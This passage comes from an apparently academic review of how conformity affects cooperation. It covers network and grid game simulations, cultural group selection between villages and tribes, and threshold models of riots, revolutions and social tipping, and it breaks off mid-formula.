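Szolnoki and Perc also tried scale-free networks, where conformity helped cooperators if each player's earnings were divided by the player's number of links. One reason to divide them is that maintaining links may reduce a player's earnings. When earnings were not divided, conformity made little difference or slightly harmed cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc point to a different danger from the one Peña and colleagues describe. Once the neighbours of a defecting conformist hub have followed it, the hub already agrees with them and will almost never change.

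Dividing the payoffs takes away the hubs' advantage in earnings, and most of the cooperation that depended on it. Conformists then raise cooperation, but from a much lower level, about the same as on a grid, so dividing the payoffs does not really repair the damage that conformity does to hubs.

The other proposal is to choose who conforms. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, compared networks with the same share of conformists in different positions. Cooperation was higher than with randomly placed conformists when players with few links were the most likely to conform, and lower when hubs were. The advantage of conformists with few links also appeared in random networks, where the number of links varies less. They also studied a grid of 640,000 players, each with four neighbours, in which some players were better than others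 at passing on their behaviour. Cooperation again did better when the less influential players conformed.

Followers who conform form uniform clusters around each leader. Everyone in a cooperating cluster earns 1 per link, while nobody in a defecting cluster earns anything, so leaders who compare payoffs tend to become cooperators. If leaders conform instead, the people who still compare payoffs have too few links to influence others.

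Most of these simulations again divide each player's payoff by their number of links, but Szolnoki and Perc report that conforming leaders also harm cooperation when payoffs are undivided, which agrees with Peña and colleagues' account of the hubs. But a "leader" in these models is only a player who has many links or is influential. The advice that leaders should not conform would mean little for a canal association whose chair knows everyone but has no imitators.

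### When conformity itself can spread

In all the models above, players never change how they learn. By contrast, Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, let players copy a neighbour's learning rule as well as the neighbour's behaviour. Whether a player adopts the rule depends on how much more the neighbour earns. Half the players on the grid start as conformists and half as payoff comparers, and each group includes cooperators and defectors.

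In the stag hunt, cooperators who conform and cooperators who compare payoffs help each other. In one example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 0.3 and the defector earns 0.89. In a well-mixed population where everyone compares payoffs, cooperation would spread only if more than 73% cooperated at the start. On a grid where everyone compares payoffs and half start as cooperators, defection takes over. When some players conform instead, everyone ends up cooperating.

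Szolnoki and Chen traced how this happens by starting the two kinds of learner in separate halves of a grid. Defectors won among the payoff comparers, which then made neighbouring conformists more likely to defect. But where conformist and payoff-comparing cooperators mixed, they survived and eventually took over. Conformist cooperators with enough cooperating neighbours keep cooperating even when a nearby defector earns more. Payoff-comparing cooperators make the border with defectors irregular, and conformist defectors can advance only along a regular one. The two kinds of defector have no similar way to help each other.

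In the snowdrift game, letting the learning rules compete also made full cooperation possible at higher temptations. A block of conformist cooperators earns 1 per link, which attracts payoff comparers to conformity, whereas a block of conformist defectors earns nothing, so nobody has a reason to copy their rule. Conformity therefore spreads mainly together with cooperation. Payoff comparers can win when a mixture of cooperators and defectors earns enough to compete with a block of conformist cooperators. In one example where conformist cooperators took over, a cooperator and a defector who met earned an average of 0.9 each. In another, where payoff comparers held most of the grid, the average was 1.16. At a temptation of 1.5, payoff comparers also win in a range where a cooperator gets little from meeting a defector.

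In the prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator who meets a defector loses something, the competition between rules gave cooperators no extra help, and they soon died out. This seems to conflict with the finding that fixed conformists rescue cooperation in such a game. Players may have given up conformity when defectors earned more, or the starting share of conformists, half the population, may have been too small. If the first explanation is right, the earlier result depends on conformists never changing their rule.

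### Groups on a network

In a public goods game on a network, each player takes part in one group centred on themselves and one centred on each neighbour. On a square grid, this puts each player in five groups of five. In *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2016) varied the share of conformists on such a grid and the multiplier r applied to contributions.

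Without conformists, cooperators died out when r was below about 3.75, coexisted with defectors between 3.75 and 5.49, and took over completely only above 5.49. Contributions are multiplied by r and shared among a group of five, so at 5.49 contributors already get back more than they put in and there is no dilemma. With 80% conformists, cooperators took over completely at r = 4. But at r = 3.75, conformist shares between 20% and 70% led to full defection, although neither side would have taken over without conformists. When nearly everyone conformed, either side could win. Conformity made the population uniform, and whether this helped cooperators depended mostly on which behaviour payoffs already favoured.

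Javarone and colleagues divided players into pure conformists and pure payoff imitators. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, published in July 2026, Manfredi and colleagues gave each player its own mix of conformity and payoff imitation. They placed 1,000 players, with four links each on average, on a ring, a small-world network (a ring with 5% of the links rewired at random) and a scale-free network. Half the players cooperated at the start, and each average comes from 300 runs.

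Each player picks a random neighbour and copies them with a probability that has two parts. The first part depends on how much more the neighbour earned. The second, the local norm, is the share of the player's neighbourhood, including the player, that behaves as the neighbour does. The weight on the local norm averages 9%, 50% or 91% in three different populations. The table gives the average share of cooperators at the end.

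| Network | r | No conformity | Norm weight 9% | Norm weight 50% | Norm weight 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 70% | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Ring | 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-world | 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Small-world | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Scale-free | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Scale-free | 3 | 70% | 68% | 33% | 43% |
| Scale-free | 4 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 49% |

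On the ring, conformity speeds up the spread of whichever strategy payoffs already favour. Nobody cooperates at r = 2 with or without it, but at r = 3 and above it helps cooperators, partly by converting isolated defectors. At r = 4, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 16, while the highest-earning of these neighbours get 12.6, so a player who compares only payoffs would keep defecting. With a norm weight of 50%, the same defector has a 0.5 × 4/5 = 40% chance of switching to cooperation in each round.

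Conformity has less effect on the small-world network. Defectors invade its looser clusters more easily, and at r = 3 cooperation almost disappears whatever the weight on the norm. At r = 4, conformity mostly just removes the remaining 8% of defectors.

On the scale-free network, a conformity weight of 9% makes almost no difference, but a weight of 50% cuts cooperation at r = 3 by more than half, to 33%. This is the share of runs that cooperators won, because with conformity every run on this network ends with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. With a weight of 91%, cooperators won between 43% and 54% of runs for r from 3 to 5, close to the 50% expected in a population that ignores payoffs. The weak influence of payoffs also explains why they won 20% of runs at r = 2, where payoffs alone would always have led to defection. Manfredi and colleagues attribute the harm to hubs that follow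 their neighbours, as Peña and colleagues had in a two-player game.

### How much depends on the copying rule

Even the benefit of clustering depends on how players copy. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) simulated the main two-player games on several kinds of grid, and on random networks with the same number of links. When players always copied their highest-earning neighbour, grids clearly raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This benefit almost disappeared under rules that involve chance, such as proportional imitation. Grids helped cooperators under all the rules only in stag hunts.

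The copying rule also explains an old disagreement about the snowdrift game. Killingback and Doebeli found that a grid promotes cooperation in this game, while Hauert and Doebeli found that a grid hinders cooperation. Roca and colleagues point out that players in the first study copied the best neighbour, whereas players in the second copied a neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference.

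In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) compared seven rules for how players update their strategies, using artificial networks and two real ones, one of them a record of e-mails at a university. The shape of the network affected cooperation under every rule in which players compared their payoffs with a neighbour's. It made no real difference when players copied a random neighbour, chose a better reply to what others had just done, or learned from their own payoffs. In one version of this last rule, the cooperation rate was 30–40%, close to the rate among people in experiments.

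Cimini and Sánchez conclude that modellers should stop using payoff comparison to describe people, because people in network experiments did not base their decisions on others' earnings. That conclusion is too strong, because people in the later Brussels experiment did respond to their neighbours' earnings. But if people rarely compare payoffs, there is little else to move those at the border of a cluster towards cooperation, and a population of conformists is as likely to end up defecting as cooperating.

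These simulations work out what would happen if people followed a given rule. They are not evidence of how people behave, and their rules differ from what experimenters have measured. A conformist in Szolnoki and Perc's grid is almost certain to join a majority of three out of four neighbours. In experiments with two options, people's overall response to a majority was often no stronger than proportional to its size, and proportional copying does not smooth the borders of clusters. In the Zaragoza experiment, the network's shape made no difference to cooperation.

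*Social influence preserves cooperative strategies in the conditional cooperator public goods game* (Allen, Skeldon and Hoyle, 2018) simulates conditional cooperators, which are closer to observed behaviour. Each player has a number a, and contributes a times the group's average contribution in the previous round, up to a maximum. Players usually move their a towards that of a neighbour who earned more. One time in ten, they instead move it towards the average a of their social contacts, regardless of what those contacts earn.

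This small amount of social influence greatly increased contributions. Without it, players contributed substantially only if each unit returned more than about 0.2 to the contributor, but with it a return of 0.05 was enough. The results were nearly the same whether players moved towards the mean of their contacts, the median or one contact picked at random. Copying a random contact involves no bias towards the majority, so the benefit did not come from conformist transmission. Any imitation that ignores payoffs slows the spread of free riding and preserves more of people's initial habits.

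Those starting habits were generous, because Allen and colleagues first drew a at random between 0 and 5, so the average player would have given two and a half times what others gave. When they drew a between 0 and 2 instead, contributions were lower throughout, and social influence slightly reduced contributions at high returns. Fischbacher and Gächter's students gave less than half a unit more for each extra unit from others. If a population started with habits like theirs, social influence of this kind would mostly preserve low contributions.

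## Can conformity spread cooperation through competition between groups?

Within a single group, conformity can preserve cooperation that is already common but cannot start it. Some anthropologists think this is enough for cooperation to spread if there are many groups. They expect a few groups to start cooperating by chance, conformity to keep them cooperating, and these groups to then do better than the rest. This would be a case of cultural group selection, in which a socially learned behaviour spreads because groups that have it outcompete, replace or are copied by other groups.

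Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point out in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that this works only if groups stay different for long enough. People who move, marry or learn across a boundary make the groups on either side more alike. Boyd and colleagues argue that conformist transmission, together with punishment and concern for reputation, makes people behave like the rest of their group and unlike their neighbours. If newcomers take up local habits quickly enough, migration no longer erases the difference. Groups that happen to have settled on cooperation can then win wars, grow faster or attract imitators.

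### Five percent from next door

Henrich and Boyd (1998) imagine two neighbouring peoples with different ideas about the proper bride price. In each generation, 95% of people learn from their own community and 5% from the other. They write that under linear copying the gap between the two communities shrinks by 5% per generation. If both peoples learn from each other, it shrinks by 10%, because each moves 5% of the way towards the other.

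Suppose 90% of people clean the canal in one village and 10% do in the next. With the same exchange and linear copying, the shares become 64% and 36% after ten generations and 55% and 45% after twenty.

Now suppose that people in each village first learn by Boyd and Richerson's S-shaped formula, with a conformist bias of strength D, and that the 5% exchange follows. Write the two shares as 1/2 + d and 1/2 − d. Conformist transmission multiplies d by 1 + D/2 − 2Dd², and the exchange multiplies it by 0.9. The gap stops changing when these two factors cancel out, which happens at

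d² = 1/4 − 1/(18D)

With D = 1/2, the villages stay at 87% and 13% indefinitely. With D = 0.2, the right-hand side is negative and the villages converge, though more slowly than under linear copying. The difference between them withstands small disturbances only if D is above one third. Just below that, a slight lead for either behaviour eventually leads both villages to adopt the same one. More exchange between the villages means that more conformity is needed to maintain the difference, and once each village learns 12.5% of its behaviour from the other, even the strongest bias (D = 1) is not enough.

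This calculation leaves out the cost of cooperating. In the earlier example of a single group with c = 0.1 and s = 0.2, full cooperation is stable when half of all learning follows the majority. Suppose defectors surround such a village, and outsiders replace a share m of its members per unit of time. The share of cooperators, x, holds steady when

(1 − x)(0.2x − 0.15) = m

The left side is never larger than 0.003, so cooperation collapses if outsiders replace more than about 0.3% of the village per unit of time. With payoffs alone, cooperation would take 22 such units to fall from 90% to 50%. By the same reasoning, a village of defectors surrounded by cooperators keeps defecting unless outsiders replace more than 2.8% of it per unit of time, a rate nine times as high. Conformity can therefore keep villages different, but it preserves defection much better than cooperation.

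### How a better norm gets out

Boyd and colleagues simulated competition between groups whose members could follow either of two norms, each of which pays best where it is common, as in a stag hunt. They left out conformity, but argue that strong enough conformity would have the same effect on costly cooperation, because it too makes both behaviours stable. In groups of 100 people who took 2% of their examples from outside the group, about 20% of the variation in behaviour was between groups when people responded weakly to payoffs, and about 80% when they responded strongly. With a strong response, this share stayed high even in very large groups.

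But these sharp differences also kept the better norm from spreading. When it was common in only one group, people in other groups copied that group's successful members. The norm did not benefit them in their own groups, where few others followed it, so it died out there.

The better norm spread after either of two changes to the model. In the first, groups without the norm were more likely to die out, and people from a surviving group resettled the empty land. Boyd and colleagues show this for 50 groups of 1,000 people, in which a group without the norm had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year. At that rate, a norm that starts in one group would reach half the groups after roughly 260 years. In the second, people copied only neighbouring groups. The neighbours of a successful group then copied its norm often enough to pass their own tipping point, and went on to influence their own neighbours.

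Something must still make cooperation common in the first group. Luck could do it in a small group. Boyd and colleagues suggest that shared experiences could too, such as the defeat in the Second World War that seems to have turned Japan from militarism towards pacifism. They also suggest that cooperation may spread along with a useful skill. They imagine a lakeside village where the weather changes and a small cooperative of low-status fishermen suddenly provides most of the food. Villagers who imitate the fishermen's methods might also pick up their habit of cooperating.

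### Punishing people who do not punish

Henrich and Boyd expect weak conformity to sustain cooperation by keeping people willing to punish defectors. But punishing helps everyone else and leaves the punisher worse off, so people who cooperate without punishing do better than punishers. The group could punish these second-order free riders, but then it would also have to punish anyone who failed to punish them, and so on.

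In Henrich and Boyd's 2001 model, this chain ends after a finite number of orders. Nobody punishes people who fail to carry out the last order of punishment, so only conformity can sustain it. When everyone cooperates and punishes, first-order punishment is rarely needed, and second-order punishment is needed only if one person defects by mistake and another mistakenly fails to punish the defection. Each further order requires one more mistake, so it reduces punishers' payoffs less on average.

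Suppose each of N people makes a mistake with probability e, punishing costs φ, and being punished costs ρ. The share of learning that must follow the majority to sustain order i is then about

(eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i − 1)

With the earlier figures (mistakes 1% of the time and φ half of ρ), this is 0.5% for the first order. In a group of 20, it falls to 0.1% for the second and 0.02% for the third. Conformity, however weak, will outweigh the cost at some order. People then have a reason to punish at the order below, because they would be punished for failing to, and so on down to cooperation.

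The approximation requires Ne to be below 1. In a group of 200 with the same error rate, somebody defects by mistake in 87% of rounds, so each further order reduces the cost by only about 13%.

Conformity can also stabilize cooperation when punishment is too mild to do so alone. If punishment takes away only 80% of what defectors gain by not cooperating, full cooperation is stable when 17% of learning follows the majority, compared with 50% if nobody punishes. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this could explain why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify.

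People probably don't often punish those who fail to punish non-punishers. This is a lesser problem, because first-order punishment already needs so little conformity. The bigger limitation is that cooperation and punishment must both be common already, so Henrich and Boyd need competition between groups to explain how they become common. Cooperative groups have an advantage only if the benefits of cooperation exceed what their members lose by cooperating, punishing and being punished.

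### Conformists at war

If conformity sometimes makes people sacrifice themselves, natural selection might be expected to remove it. One explanation for its survival is that it helps people in other parts of life. Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn asked whether conformity could evolve even if cooperation were the only problem people faced (*When in Rome, do as the Romans do*, 2007).

One simulation followed 128 groups over 2,000 years. People inherit one of two learning rules: conformists do whatever is most common in their group, and the others tend to copy people with higher payoffs. Each person defects, cooperates, or cooperates and also punishes defectors. Every year the groups pair off at random, and 1.5% of the pairs go to war. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and its members and their offspring then occupy both territories.

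Without conformists, punishment gradually declines. With the payoffs Guzmán and colleagues chose, defectors do worse than cooperators as long as more than a quarter of the group punishes. But whenever someone defects, punishing them lowers the punishers' own payoffs, so cooperators who don't punish slowly replace them. Eventually fewer than a quarter punish, and defectors take over. Conformists halt this decline because they keep punishing no matter how much it lowers their payoffs. Conforming also benefits them when they move between groups, because a conformist who arrives from a group of defectors adopts the new group's behaviour at once and avoids punishment.

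When the model included both conformists and punishment, cooperation was high and rose with group size, up to the largest groups, which had 1,024 people. It stayed high when wars were half as frequent or migration was five times as common. Even without punishment, conformists made cooperation possible in much larger groups.

However, the simulations started with one group made up entirely of conformists who cooperated and punished, so they show how such a group could take over but not how it could arise. These conformists also ignored payoffs and followed even the narrowest majority, whereas people in experiments give others' choices only modest weight.

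### One cooperator among defectors

Molleman and colleagues removed this head start by beginning the many-group version of their model with a single cooperator in a population of 1,000, divided into between 10 and 200 groups. People sometimes compare payoffs with a member of another group and may copy that person, but these comparisons are so rare that every group becomes uniform again before the next one. To spread through the population, cooperation therefore has to take over each group in turn, starting from a single cooperator each time.

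Cooperation was more likely to take over the whole population when more of people's learning was conformist. Molleman and colleagues point out that this could be because people who conform more also copy high earners less, and copying high earners drives cooperators out. To separate the two effects, they compared conformists with people who copied someone at random as often as the conformists copied the majority. Cooperation spread more easily with random copying across the whole range they studied.

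The reason is clear from what happens within a single group. The figures below come from their formulas for groups of 30, with the same settings as the earlier table for groups of that size. In both rows, half of all learning is payoff-based imitation.

| The other half of learning | Lone cooperator takes over a group of defectors | Lone defector takes over a group of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Random copying | 0.2% | 16% |
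| Conformity | 0.002% | 0.2% |

Conformity protects cooperative groups by making a lone defector about 80 times less likely to take one over. But it also makes a lone cooperator about 100 times less likely to take over a group of defectors. That cooperator is under pressure to switch back because defectors earn more and are the majority. The protection doesn't help cooperation get started, because a lone cooperator has to take over a group of defectors before there is a cooperative group to protect.

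Whether random copying is the right comparison depends on what people would do if they did not conform. In this model, conformity improves cooperation's chances if people would otherwise imitate the successful, but not if they would otherwise copy somebody at random or keep their parents' habits.

### Replacing a group or copying from it

A second study from the same year explains much of the disagreement. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, simulated 50 groups of 20 people and varied how the groups compete. Under replacement, a less successful group may become an exact copy of a more successful one, as after a conquest. Under contagion, one member of a less successful group copies one member of a more successful group. They made replacement 20 times rarer per comparison, so that the expected number of people changing their behaviour was the same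 either way.

Within groups, people copied members with higher payoffs part of the time. Otherwise they followed the majority of three randomly chosen members, copied one member at random or copied a fixed leader. At the start, one group contained only cooperators and the other groups contained only defectors.

Under contagion, cooperation was less likely to spread with conformity than with random copying. If a single cooperator appears among 19 defectors, any three people include at most one cooperator, so conformists never copy the newcomer. Under replacement, conformity helped, because everyone in a new group starts out cooperating and conformity then keeps defectors out. The benefit was modest and greatest when contact between groups was rare. With more frequent contact, people who randomly copied outsiders brought in defection faster than conformity could remove it.

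When all 50 groups started with only defectors and individuals occasionally tried something new, conformity hindered cooperation even with group replacement, because it suppressed each new cooperator. The benefit of conformity in models of warring groups therefore depends on assuming that one group already cooperates.

Copying a leader worked better. It makes groups uniform, as conformity does, but doesn't favour whatever is already common, so a leader who starts cooperating can convert a group of defectors. It helped cooperation under both replacement and contagion, whether or not a cooperative group existed at the start. However, the simulated leaders were chosen at random and had no interests of their own, whereas a real leader might keep part of what the group produces.

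These results also conflict with Boyd and colleagues' claim that a good norm can spread if people copy only neighbouring groups. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing found that this arrangement only slowed things down. The results probably differ because Boyd and colleagues' norm benefits those who follow it once it is common in their group, whereas cooperators in a social dilemma always earn less than the defectors in their group. In the earlier example of the two kinds of village, cooperation would have to spread into defecting villages at least nine times as fast as defection spread into cooperative ones.

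Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, had already found that conformity strongly hinders the evolution of costly helping, while copying a leader allows it in groups of any size. In their model, groups dissolve every generation and new ones form at random. Boyd and colleagues reply that this assumption rules out any benefit from conformity, because conformity is supposed to help by keeping a cooperative group cooperative over time, and no group in the model lasts long enough for that. The reply is fair, but it also implies that conformity doesn't help cooperators unless groups last and stay fairly separate.

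Contagion also faces a problem unrelated to conformity. *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* (Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, 2008) compares behaviour that spreads through imitation with behaviour that children inherit from their parents. Helpers' children leave more room at home when they move away, but when outsiders imitate helpers, the helpers stay and keep competing with their groupmates for imitators. This competition can reduce the advantage of helping, and in some cases people do better by harming their groupmates. Boyd and colleagues object that this model, too, assumes that contact between groups mixes behaviour faster than payoffs change it.

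### Differences between real groups

Human groups remain different despite a great deal of contact. Boyd and colleagues cite estimates by Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) that the share of cultural variation lying between neighbouring countries is at least ten times the share of genetic variation. The boundary between Romance and Germanic languages still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although many people have crossed it. People on the two sides also differ in their norms and some of their economic behaviour.

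Such differences could have causes other than conformist transmission. Someone who moves from a French-speaking to a German-speaking town has good reason to learn German even without a bias towards the majority, because they need to be understood. Henrich and Boyd list punishment as another way to keep groups distinct. They add that societies may have found different solutions to the same problem and would lose out by abandoning them. They more confidently reject differences in environment as a general explanation. The Machiguenga and the Yora, for example, live in overlapping parts of the Peruvian Amazon and use the same technology, but the Machiguenga live in egalitarian family groups, while the Yora live in larger, hierarchical groups and raid their neighbours.

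Lehmann and Feldman's results suggest another possibility, that groups are uniform because many of their members copied the same few people. If everyone copies a leader with probability τ, the chance that two members of a large group share the same source is about τ². Boyd and colleagues doubt that this could explain why four million Kamba in East Africa share a language and many beliefs. They also cite a survey that asked residents of a Fijian village of 210 people whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. The answers imply that two villagers would get their knowledge of a topic from the same person only 3% to 5% of the time. But the survey may be a poor guide to how moral norms spread, because a preacher or ruler can reach far more people than a villager who knows about yams.

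Cooperation experiments give less support to the first step of the argument. In Groningen, groups of people who preferred to look at others' choices did not become more uniform than other groups. In Honduras, individuals' contributions diverged, but the changes from round to round did not seem to come from conformist transmission.

Evidence that groups replace one another comes mainly from history and ethnography. The Nuer and the Dinka lived side by side in southern Sudan with similar technology. Dinka tribes were no larger than a wet-season camp, while the Nuer organised themselves by descent through the male line and could gather far more people from a wider area. After 1820 the Nuer began to conquer Dinka land. According to Henrich and Boyd, after more than a century on that land no Nuer had become Dinka, but many conquered Dinka had adopted Nuer practices. This resembles replacement,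 where a culture can disappear even though many of its people survive. However, it is only one conquest, and it does not show that conformity kept the Nuer united or that the Dinka changed by copying a majority.

Boyd and colleagues based the 1.5% annual risk of group extinction in their simulation on observations of tribal societies by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995). If that rate is typical, it takes centuries for some groups to replace others. Such replacement might help explain why some societies have strong traditions of joint work, but it could not revive a lapsed work day within a farmer's lifetime. People would have to copy a more successful village nearby, and conformity would slow that copying.

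## How many people must act before the rest join?

Sociologists use thresholds to explain how collective action can spread suddenly, as when a protest fills a square in an afternoon. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins. A farmer who would clean a shared canal alone has a threshold of zero, while a neighbour who would come only after half the valley had turned up has a threshold of one half.

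### One missing person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

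If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet newspapers would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what their crowd does.

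Thresholds in this model come from costs and benefits. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so people join once the benefits to them exceed the costs. Teachers without tenure probably have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because they risk more if few others strike. A threshold therefore doesn't measure conformity. In a strict social dilemma such as Kim's irrigation project, people have a threshold only if they care about something besides payoffs, such as approval or fairness.

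Chance also affects how many people join. Suppose each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city, and 100 residents gather at random. The crowd has a 37% chance of including nobody with a threshold of zero, and a further 14% chance of including one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half of such crowds therefore have at most one rioter.

Granovetter used this to reinterpret a study of American cities in the 1960s, which found that the size of a city's Black population predicted disorders far better than local conditions did. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one large riot, compared with 10% for a city with one incident. A larger city with more incidents can therefore be more likely to have a large riot even if its residents are no angrier.

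### Where the curve crosses the diagonal

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, everyone with a threshold up to r(t) takes part in the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Participation stops changing where the graph of F meets the 45-degree line, F(x) = x. A crossing from above is stable, because participation slightly below it rises, and participation slightly above it falls if people can also drop out. A crossing from below is a tipping point, because participation moves away from it in either direction.

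Suppose people's thresholds for joining follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The share of people whose thresholds are met equals the share already participating at about 1%, 14% and 100%. Starting from nobody, participation stops at about 1%, but if something brought 15% of people out at once, everyone else would follow.

If the standard deviation rises to 12, participation stops at about 4%. Just above 12.2, the two lower crossings meet and disappear. At 13, participation climbs slowly from 3% to 16%, then jumps to 23%, 45%, 94% and finally almost everyone. The average threshold is still 25%, but a slightly wider spread of thresholds has turned a riot of a few people into one that nearly everyone joins. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological explanation for so large a jump beyond the arithmetic.

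### Thresholds and a shared curve

Like the adoption curve, F gives the next share from the current one. If most thresholds lie near one half, F is S-shaped, and attendance figures alone could not distinguish it from conformist transmission. But under conformist transmission everyone follows the same S-shaped curve and has the same chance of joining, whereas with fixed thresholds the same people always go first. A researcher could tell the two apart by showing the same person the same majority several times, since someone with a fixed threshold would respond the same way each time.

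Granovetter's riot shows how differently thresholds and linear copying can behave even when their curves are similar. When x people are rioting, x + 1 people have thresholds of x or less, so F almost coincides with the diagonal, which is the curve for linear copying. Under linear copying, the number of rioters would drift at random, but with thresholds it grows by one at each step until it reaches a number that is nobody's threshold.

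Thresholds also help explain the weak response that Natsumeda and colleagues found in imagined everyday dilemmas. Assuming nobody became less willing to cooperate as others joined, only about a quarter of their participants had a threshold that the others could reach. The rest would have cooperated or refused whatever the others did.

### Hidden opposition

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that seem inevitable in hindsight surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from abroad, told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest.

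Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people publicly express a preference they do not hold. In his model, people gain more from publicly supporting a side when it has more supporters, but they dislike hiding their true views. No single person can change the outcome, so each considers only these personal gains and losses.

A simple version shows how this creates thresholds. Let x measure a person's private opposition to the government, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition. Suppose supporting a side brings a reward equal to its share of supporters. Honesty adds x/2 for someone who joins the opposition and (1 − x)/2 for someone who supports the government. A person then joins the opposition if

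S + x/2 > (1 − S) + (1 − x)/2

which simplifies to S > 3/4 − x/2. Someone who is privately torn (x = 1/2) has a threshold of 50%, and someone who completely rejects the government (x = 1) has a threshold of 25%.

If everyone goes from being torn about the government to rejecting it completely, all thresholds fall from 50% to 25%, but everyone still supports it in public as long as they expect no opposition. A rumour that 30% have turned against it would now lead everyone to oppose it openly. People would also do so without waiting for one another if a lost war or a split among the rulers reduced the reward for loyalty by more than half.

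Discontent can make a revolution possible without starting one. Once a revolution begins, people reveal grievances they had kept to themselves, and historians can easily find causes that nobody saw beforehand.

This account is hard to test because researchers cannot easily measure hidden opposition before a revolution, and afterwards former loyalists have good reason to claim they always opposed the old government. A population that changed its mind in the last few weeks could look much the same as one that had been hiding its opposition.

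### Several contacts instead of one

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone sees the whole crowd. When he simulated crowds in which people gave their friends' behaviour more weight than strangers', the riot of 100 people usually shrank to a single rioter. Friendships within a crowd can therefore affect the outcome as much as people's own preferences do.

A rumour or a disease can pass through one contact, and a few links between distant people help it spread. People may take up a risky or unfamiliar behaviour only after seeing several of their contacts do so. Sociologists call this complex contagion, and links between distant people can hinder it.

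If 1,000 people form a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on each side, and each adopts a behaviour once two contacts have, then two neighbours are enough to spread it round the whole ring. The next person along on each side is linked to both of them and adopts, then the next, and so on. If everyone instead has four contacts picked at random, two initial adopters have less than a 2% chance of sharing a contact, so the behaviour almost always stops with them.

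In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested how network structure affects the spread of a behavior, using an online health community of 1,528 people. Some participants had contacts who were also linked to one another, while others had the same number of contacts chosen at random. They could learn about a health forum only through messages telling them that a contact had joined. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random networks, and membership spread about four times as fast in the clustered ones.

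People were more likely to join a free forum after several of their contacts had joined. But someone with three contacts in the forum had also received three messages, so repeated reminders could explain part of the effect. Joining a free forum is also far less risky than joining a strike, where people might need even more reassurance from others.

Networks can also create differences in thresholds. Two farmers might both follow the rule "come once two friends have come", but the one whose friends always turn up early will join when overall attendance is much lower. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* shows mathematically that such social interaction can produce a broad distribution of thresholds.

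### A minority that never gives in

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people formed ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same face. The partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Nobody knew how large the group was, but every group soon settled on a name.

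The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted it. Two of the groups differed by one confederate, and most of the other participants adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

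Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember roughly their last 12 meetings and use whichever name was more common in them. Suppose a quarter of a large population is committed to always using the new name, and the others choose at random after a tie. At first, the new name is the more common one in only 1.4% of the others' memories, and it ties in 4%. But the few who switch make the new name more common, so more people switch, until nearly everyone has. This happens only if the committed share is above about 24%. At 20%, the process stalls with fewer than 2% of the others using the new name.

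The 25% figure applies to a committed minority. In this model, if nobody were committed, the new name would spread by itself only once more than half of people used it. A committed minority can be smaller than that because its members keep using the new name however often they fail to match their partners. The confederates were there to do this, but real reformers would have to put up with the failed matches themselves.

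### When those who start must pay

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), change had to come from the participants themselves. The experiment had 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the computer paired students at random and each chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue. The payoffs then gradually changed, individual by individual, until everyone earned more from green.

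Two students who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger when fewer people in the group shared their choice. Let b be the extra reward from green, p the largest possible penalty and x the share who choose green. If the penalty is p times the share who choose the other colour, someone who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − x)², and someone who chooses blue expects to lose px². Green is then better if b > p(1 − 2x), so the tipping threshold is

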